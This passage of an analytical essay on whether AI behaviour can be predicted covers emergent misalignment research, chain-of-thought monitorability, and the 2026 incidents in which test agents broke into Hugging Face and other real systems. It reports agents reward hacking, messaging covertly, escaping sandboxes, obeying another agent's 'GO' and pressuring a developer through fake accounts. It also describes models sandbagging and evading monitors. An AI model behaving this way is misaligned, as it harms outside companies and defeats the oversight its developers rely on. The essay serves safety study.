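Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways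 to make money.

Reinforcement learning produced similar results. The score a model receives for an answer contains much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspected that training was strengthening something the model had already learned.

To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 questions that might draw out malicious answers, then compared how active each of 2.1 million features was in the two models. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment.

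The most effective feature represented what the paper called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Some of the reasoning models trained with bad rewards also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. This would explain why such narrow training had such broad effects. The model had learned to represent malicious characters during pre-training, and training on wrong answers strengthened those representations, which can shape its answers on any subject.

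### Whether the explanation allowed new predictions

The explanation came after the surprise, but it helped with some later forecasts. Among the models that Wang and colleagues studied, a single question was enough for the most relevant features to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. The toxic persona feature sometimes signalled misalignment before the ordinary test, which scores a sample of answers, detected any. A developer who monitored the feature during fine-tuning could have stopped early. The misalignment caused by insecure code was also easy to suppress, requiring only 200 harmless examples.

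Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the account on four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good answers. For the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, they used the autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2. Strengthening one feature that is active when people try to talk a model into an "evil" mode made an aligned version of the model give misaligned answers 62% of the time.

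The team used the labels to pick about 30 promising features in each model, but only a fifth of these caused misalignment when strengthened. How much a feature had increased during fine-tuning did not predict whether strengthening it would cause misalignment. Still, in three of the models, features chosen by label produced misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for features chosen at random. Reading the labels can therefore shorten the search, but researchers still have to run the experiment to learn what a feature does.

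Vetter's group also tested whether, if malicious characters come from pre-training on human writing, more of that writing might bring them out. The researchers searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model made from them did.

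The features explain how the misalignment works once it exists, but they don't fully explain what sets it off. This is a serious gap, because a developer choosing training data needs to know in advance which data will do damage. Vetter and colleagues used only one random seed, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. They cite other research that found data were more likely to cause misalignment if their features lay close to toxic ones inside the model. If that finding holds up, developers could screen data before training.

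Premise 3 is therefore partly right about this case. Nobody seems to have foreseen the effect without an explanation, and a partial explanation led to partial forecasts.

### What written reasoning reveals

Most people who oversee AI systems use evidence that is much easier to obtain, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning can be very explicit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found that one agent had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope. According to VandeHei and Allen, the agent then wrote that it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it too.

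Reading a model's written reasoning can improve predictions of its behaviour even if nobody understands the network that produced it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In some of the 13 evaluations, the researchers changed the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a second model could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. An exception was a test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear, on which monitors did very badly.

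A model's written reasoning is not a full record of what happened inside it. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, describes earlier experiments in which models' stated reasoning left out influences that demonstrably changed their answers. In others, researchers cut short or altered the reasoning. On many tasks, this changed larger models' answers less than smaller models' answers, which suggests that the larger models depended less on what they had written.

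Xin tested this on a puzzle in which every correct step is known. A model tracks four letters in four boxes as pairs of boxes swap their contents. For example, if the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the correct state is B, A, C, D. Xin replaces this state in the model's written reasoning with C, A, B, D. When the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written step will continue with C, A, D, B, while one that has tracked the letters internally will continue with B, A, D, C.

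These are the results for the post-trained Qwen3 models:

| Parameters | Answer follows the altered step | Correct after two swaps with no written steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 9% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 23% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 46% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 45% |
| 14 billion | 99.6% | 58% |

Larger models relied more on their written steps, partly because the smallest could hardly do the puzzle at all. But the pattern remained when Xin counted only problems that a model had solved correctly up to the altered step. On those problems, the rate rose from 44% for the smallest model to 99.6% for the largest.

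The last column shows the opposite danger, that larger models could do more of the puzzle without writing anything. With four or more swaps, every capable model still had to write out its steps to do better than chance. But none had more than 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model might manage more swaps internally. Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a task is too long for the model to do without it, and that length changes as models improve.

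### Models that reason less in readable text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called written reasoning a useful but possibly fragile source of evidence, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported an encouraging result, because a model that cannot choose what appears in its reasoning will have difficulty keeping a bad intention out of it.

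Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a change for the worse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

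By OpenAI's other measures, Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI said it had not intended this. A press report attributed the change to a new technique for improving performance, reportedly looping, but OpenAI disputed that. In looping, a model passes activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which allows more calculation without any more text for a person to read.

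Looping does not always make a model harder to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two small models with four, six and eight loops. In ordinary conditions, the larger model's average monitorability score was 74.7% with four loops and 74.8% with eight, but the model's score rose from 57% to 71% on health questions and fell from 65% to 51% on science questions. In stress tests that pushed the models to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor, more loops lowered scores on logic, science and engineering questions, while scores on the other five kinds of question stayed fairly stable.

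A broader explanation is how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write, as indirect signs that they may be hard to monitor. Models with lower perplexity after pre-training could do more without written reasoning. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it falls whenever loss does. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

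draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. If the link is reliable, developers can partly forecast this loss of readability, because loss is the quantity that scaling laws predict best. It would be an odd sort of support for the argument, with models becoming harder to understand in a fairly predictable way.

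Developers can make a model easier to monitor by using more computation. In 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that a smaller model given longer to reason could nearly match the performance of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Another option is to train models directly to produce readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less readable, and also helped with unaltered models. The reward does not involve a monitor, so training is less likely to teach the model to fool one. It is unknown whether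 the method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

### Whether larger models are harder to understand

The loss of readable reasoning is the best recent evidence for premise 2. People who audit models also report more difficulty. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that auditing was getting hard and that "we're going to need new techniques", such as ones based on interpretability. But audits can become harder for reasons other than complicated internal workings, such as a model recognising that it is being tested or having fewer obvious faults left to find.

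The volume of evidence is another reason. VandeHei and Allen report that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much to read that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. Each message might have been easy enough to understand, but there were too many for people to read.

Evidence about internal features is less favourable to premise 2. Bigger models need bigger and more expensive tools, and those tools are far behind the largest models. Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, while the largest current models have trillions. This shows that a full explanation takes more resources, but it doesn't show that each part is harder to explain. Vetter found the clearest single feature in the largest of four models, and the fewest useful features in the two smallest. Four models are too few to establish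 a trend, and the autoencoder for the largest also had twice as many features as the others.

Understanding models would also take less work if different models developed similar internal features, because researchers could reuse what they had learned. There is some evidence that they do. Fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthened the same broad kinds of feature in all four of Vetter's models, including features for sarcasm and manipulation, and the strongest feature in Gemma 3 27B resembled the toxic persona in GPT-4o. These similarities do not show that models become more alike as they get larger.

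Some regularities also appear during training. Kendiukhov describes a study of 34 models by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much each model's predictions improved when it could use earlier parts of a text. In every model with more than one layer, this improvement rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of loss. The final level was similar across model sizes. The rise happened at the same time as attention heads that copy earlier patterns formed, and the simpler heads they depend on had formed first.

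A developer who saw the simpler heads appear could therefore expect the copying ability to follow. Kendiukhov argues that researchers should use such signs to detect unsafe abilities during training, while developers can still intervene. This requires knowing which signs to look for. Researchers had already worked out how copying works in small models, and a frontier model trained on 10 trillion tokens would pass this stage in the first 0.05% of its training. The abilities that worry people most come much later, and researchers have not yet identified the components that precede them.

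## Many agents acting together, and the incidents of 2026

Even if developers could fully explain one model, they would not know what a thousand copies of it would do once the copies could exchange messages, because some of the complexity lies in the connections between the agents and in the software and organisation around them. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether people can prevent accidents in such complex systems. Their debate helps in judging the incidents of 2026, when AI agents that were being tested broke into real companies' systems.

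### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He explains in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that four things went wrong at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

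Designers have difficulty planning for combinations of failures because there are so many. A plant with 100 parts that can fail has 100 possible single failures but about 3.9 million possible combinations of four.

Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in a system with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one can show up in the other. The other property is tight coupling, which means that there is little slack. Steps have to follow in a fixed order and without delay, and operators have few substitutes for a part that fails. The examples in this table are Perrow's:

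| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power plant |

A dam can fail disastrously, but people can trace the failure to a broken component. People in a university affect one another in surprising ways, but a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, an unexpected problem can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are part of how the system works, although he thought they were rare. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign any system in which one such accident could kill hundreds of people.

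In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) counted an accident as a "normal accident" only if everyone involved had tried very hard to be safe. Chernobyl and Fukushima did not meet that test. The company that ran Fukushima had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, so Perrow blamed its management and thought that complexity and coupling had only contributed.

### The reply from high-reliability research

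Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as American air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their argument that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The leaders of these organisations put safety first, provide backups, let the people closest to a problem act on it, and learn from near misses. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into advice for managers, including to watch for weak signals of unexpected events.

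In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons. Perrow's theory explained them better. His summary of this research, *Limits of safety*, explains that extra safety devices often produced hidden common-mode failures, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Rivalry between groups also kept the organisations from learning from their mistakes. But near-accidents are ambiguous evidence, because each one shows both that some safeguards failed and that something else prevented a disaster.

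Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately loosened its coupling, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. Its success therefore fits Perrow's theory. The high-reliability researchers wrote that people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which no AI developer can say.

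Dulac and colleagues nevertheless consider Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he examined was redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, separate the parts of a system, or limit the damage from an accident without listing every possible cause. A shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

### Complexity and coupling among agents

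Developers usually test agents one at a time, and so miss the effects that agents have on one another. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, expresses the risk of a group of *n* agents as:

*R*(group) = Σ *R*(*i*) + Σ *φ*(*i*, *j*) + effects that involve three or more agents

*R*(*i*) is the risk from agent *i* alone, and *φ*(*i*, *j*) is the extra risk from the interaction between agents *i* and *j*. Counting each direction of influence separately, a group of 1,200 agents has 1,200 *R* terms and about 1.4 million *φ* terms, most of which will be zero because most pairs never interact. The formula can't be used to forecast risk until someone estimates *φ*, but it does show that tests of single agents leave out the risk from interactions.

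How far a problem spreads depends on *k*, the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes it. When *k* is below 1, a problem that starts in one agent reaches 1/(1 − *k*) agents on average, which is 10 if *k* is 0.90 and 20 if *k* is 0.95. A small error in estimating *k* can therefore double the forecast. When *k* is above 1, the problem may spread through the whole group. *The CASE Framework* recommends keeping *k* below 1, for example by controlling what agents can write to shared memory and by using different underlying models for critical work.

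Groups of agents often have what Perrow called interactive complexity. Copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, and agents can influence one another through any file or service they share. Operators mostly have only indirect evidence of what the agents are doing, such as logs and written reasoning.

It is less clear whether they are tightly coupled. Agents can act quickly and without rest. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days of the July attack, or roughly five a minute. But a developer can usually stop a test with little loss, provided somebody notices that something is wrong. A reactor core, by contrast, keeps producing heat after operators shut it down.

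Researchers had described this danger before 2026. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) classified the unintended behaviour of groups of agents, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warned of rare cascades and "inherent unpredictability" in AI and the world around it. These warnings were correct but too general for a developer to learn from them which test to stop.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

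In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left messages for one another on a shared service, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

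OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at its height, over 90% quickly joined in.

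The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

Agents also changed one another's behaviour. One agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

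Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

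OpenAI blames four patterns in the models' conduct:

- They cheated to earn a reward, which researchers call reward hacking.
- They kept trying when a task seemed impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from other agents.

OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later gave the model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The wording of the original instructions may also have mattered, but OpenAI did not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

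Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Someone who knew which tasks were impossible could have predicted fairly well which agents would look for help.

Training is a more likely cause of the event than model size. OpenAI describes the main model, an internal one that it never meant to release, as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. Agents running Sol made up about 5% of those involved, but this does not show that Sol was safer, because the figure also depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI launched and how long they ran. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the system both became more common over the course of a training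 run that contributed to the main model.

### The warnings before July

The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messaging and the unauthorized access. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service, and it stopped working. The security team fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which inadvertently erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had created a new board.

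OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report as describing warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. No one at OpenAI seems to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. But a second message board should not have surprised the company by July, because agents had already made one under nearly the same conditions.

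### Anthropic's four cases, and others

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four cases involving four models and seven test runs. In every run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

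The four models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were not.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, it usually carried on.
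- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The research model's case shows how hard it can be to predict what a model will do in a single run. Errors tend to vary more between attempts on long tasks, and this model might stop or continue when put in the same situation again. Anthropic concedes that the good outcome may have been lucky.

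Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways: they were reckless, and their reasoning was biased, reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Its researchers had edited the record to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, and the model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers could not find a single cause in its training.

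Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults before and does not consider them a new kind of misalignment, but it had not foreseen how severe they could be. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When researchers built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved in these ways about 30% of the time. Mythos 5's behavior was therefore quite predictable once researchers had devised the right test.

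In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the same model, Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a misconfiguration cannot explain the incident. The institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models do better in such tests. The models may have improved, or they may be better at noticing that they are being tested.

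Meta reported a similar incident, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Google has since confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

### Foreseeing a kind of failure and foreseeing an instance

The Hugging Face attack can be read as a case in which interaction among agents produced conduct that nobody could have forecast. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) in July. The agent that paused and then obeyed another agent's "GO" fits this reading, since testing that agent alone might have shown only its reluctance. The speed with which nearly every active agent joined in also fits.

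The evidence for this reading has limits. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI agents they used to read the records may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. It is also hard to say how many of the 700 agents would have attacked an outside company alone, because there was no comparison in which they had no message board.

On the other reading, the agents pursued a target by means their developers did not want, which was familiar behavior, and only the timing and scale were surprising. Researchers have known about this problem, called reward hacking, for at least a decade. In an example from OpenAI, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. According to The Decoder, METR had published a report in May 2026 on 44 incidents at the leading AI companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions,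 with some escaping from test environments or trying to hide what they had done.

Anthropic's cases support the second reading. Its agents worked alone and still broke into real companies, so interaction between agents is not necessary for this kind of harm. Interaction probably explains why OpenAI's incident became so large and lasted so long.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate predicting a kind of failure from predicting a particular instance of it. An insurer can be confident that some houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, researchers had good reason to expect that a capable agent with an impossible task, plenty of time and weak barriers would cheat, and might do harm in the process, though nobody could have predicted which agent it would be, at which company, or on what day.

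A forecast of a kind of behavior also has to be narrow enough to act on. Predicting that "agents will sometimes cheat" would not have led anyone to protect Hugging Face. A narrower forecast, that "agents that we are trying to keep apart will communicate through any service they share", would have given OpenAI a reason to separate them or delay the test. Some of its staff had seen this happen in May. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes another message board used by OpenAI agents, which outside researchers found on an obscure German wiki.

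The incidents only partly support premise 4, that unpredictable systems with wide powers can do grave harm. The agents did damage, but some of it came from a misconfiguration, missing safeguards and warnings that never reached the right people. So the Hugging Face attack was not a normal accident by Perrow's strict test. It looks more like what the sociologist Barry Turner called a failure of foresight, in which people overlook early signs of a disaster.

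*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers a related explanation, taken from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they come to see breaking it as normal. This may describe AI development in general, but it fits the events of July less well, because the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board and so could not have grown used to it.

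Hindsight can make an accident look easier to foresee than it was. Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe, then judged to have been an accident waiting to happen when they returned after an accident. He also complains that when investigators find two suspicious conditions at an accident site, they rarely check how many other plants have the same conditions but no accident. Likewise, OpenAI's staff may have seen many other odd signals in May that didn't lead to an incident.

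There is also an opposite bias, since studying only accidents makes people seem worse at predicting them than they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), drawing on Perrow, observes that designers who foresee a failure will usually redesign the system to prevent it. The failures that remain are mostly ones that people did not foresee or chose to ignore.

Anthropic's searches come closer to the comparison Perrow wanted, because they included runs in which nothing went wrong. The first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot, or about one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious as the four. Break-ins were rare in the first search, but Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in about four out of five attempts at the rebuilt exercise. The two rates cover different models and situations, so they are not directly comparable.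 But knowing that an exercise had no permitted solution would have helped a forecaster much more than knowing the average rate.

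## What tests can show before a model is used

Developers rely mainly on tests to decide whether a model is safe to use, but tests can miss rare misbehavior. Anthropic's first search found break-ins like those of July 2026 in about one run in 23,500. If an agent misbehaved at that rate, a developer who ran 3,000 tests would have an 88% chance of seeing nothing wrong. How much developers can learn from tests depends on how many they run and how closely the tests resemble real use.

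### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The last column of this table applies that limit to a service with 100 million uses a day.

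| Clean tests | Failure rate is below | Failures a day that could still occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does. These figures assume that every failure is noticed. If an automatic grader misses half of them, 3 million tests with no recorded failures show only that the rate is below 2 in a million.

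When a test reveals a failure, developers often train the model further. This can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so strictly speaking, the tests that the earlier version passed no longer count as evidence about the retrained one.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that nobody could demonstrate the reliability that some safety-critical software was supposed to have. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that the immediate trigger was a demand for a failure probability below 10^−9 per hour. By the rule above, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand running in parallel.

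Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence. Engineers can extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix faults, calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, or cite good working practices. Combining these with testing seemed to support somewhat stronger claims about reliability, but not nearly strong enough ones. They concluded that engineers had to design systems knowing that there was not yet a way to show they were reliable enough.

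Most uses of a chatbot don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10^−9, and a company can run millions of test conversations cheaply. But AI developers can't read a model the way engineers could read the instructions in the software Littlewood and Strigini wrote about, and even reading those instructions wasn't enough to show such a low failure rate.

### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

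Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing.

Jones and colleagues start with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 499 times in 500, the request's elicitation probability is 0.002, even though a single trial would probably make it look harmless. Much of the danger in a large service comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high those probabilities will be as the number of prompts grows.

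Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. For large *n*, they assume a power law:

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *cn*^(−*k*)

They estimate *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set, then extend the curve. In this invented example, −ln *Q* shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in *n*:

| One prompt in | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
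| 100 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 0.034 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 0.08 |

A developer with 1,000 test prompts could measure only the first two rows. The riskiest of those prompts would work about once in 400 attempts, so the developer might never see it work. Among a million prompts, one is forecast to work about once in 12 attempts.

Small risks also add up across prompts. If a million people each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of drawing out dangerous instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the instructions.

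To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been enormous, though mostly in cases where the forecast and the true probability were both tiny. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

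Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

They also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, for jobs such as sales or medicine, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the model only chose between two written options, and it might act differently with real tools.

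The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mixture. Attackers break this assumption when they study a model and adapt. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, so a different test set could give a noticeably different curve. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the curve to continue, but nobody has tested it over that range.

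Even so, the result counts against premise 3, that nobody can predict a system that nobody understands. The researchers forecast behaviour that had not yet appeared in their tests, without explaining any of the model's internal workings.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a model on real user conversations instead of invented prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one way to do this. The researchers took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Automatic graders counted the failures, and the researchers used the result to forecast how often the model would fail after release.

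They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases. The older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7.

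Replay had a harder time beating the assumption that rates would not change. It came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. This is partly because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 11 kinds whose rates did change substantially, replay came closer for 8. Replay is therefore most useful to a developer when a new model differs from the last one, which is also when surprises are most likely.

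The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the service.

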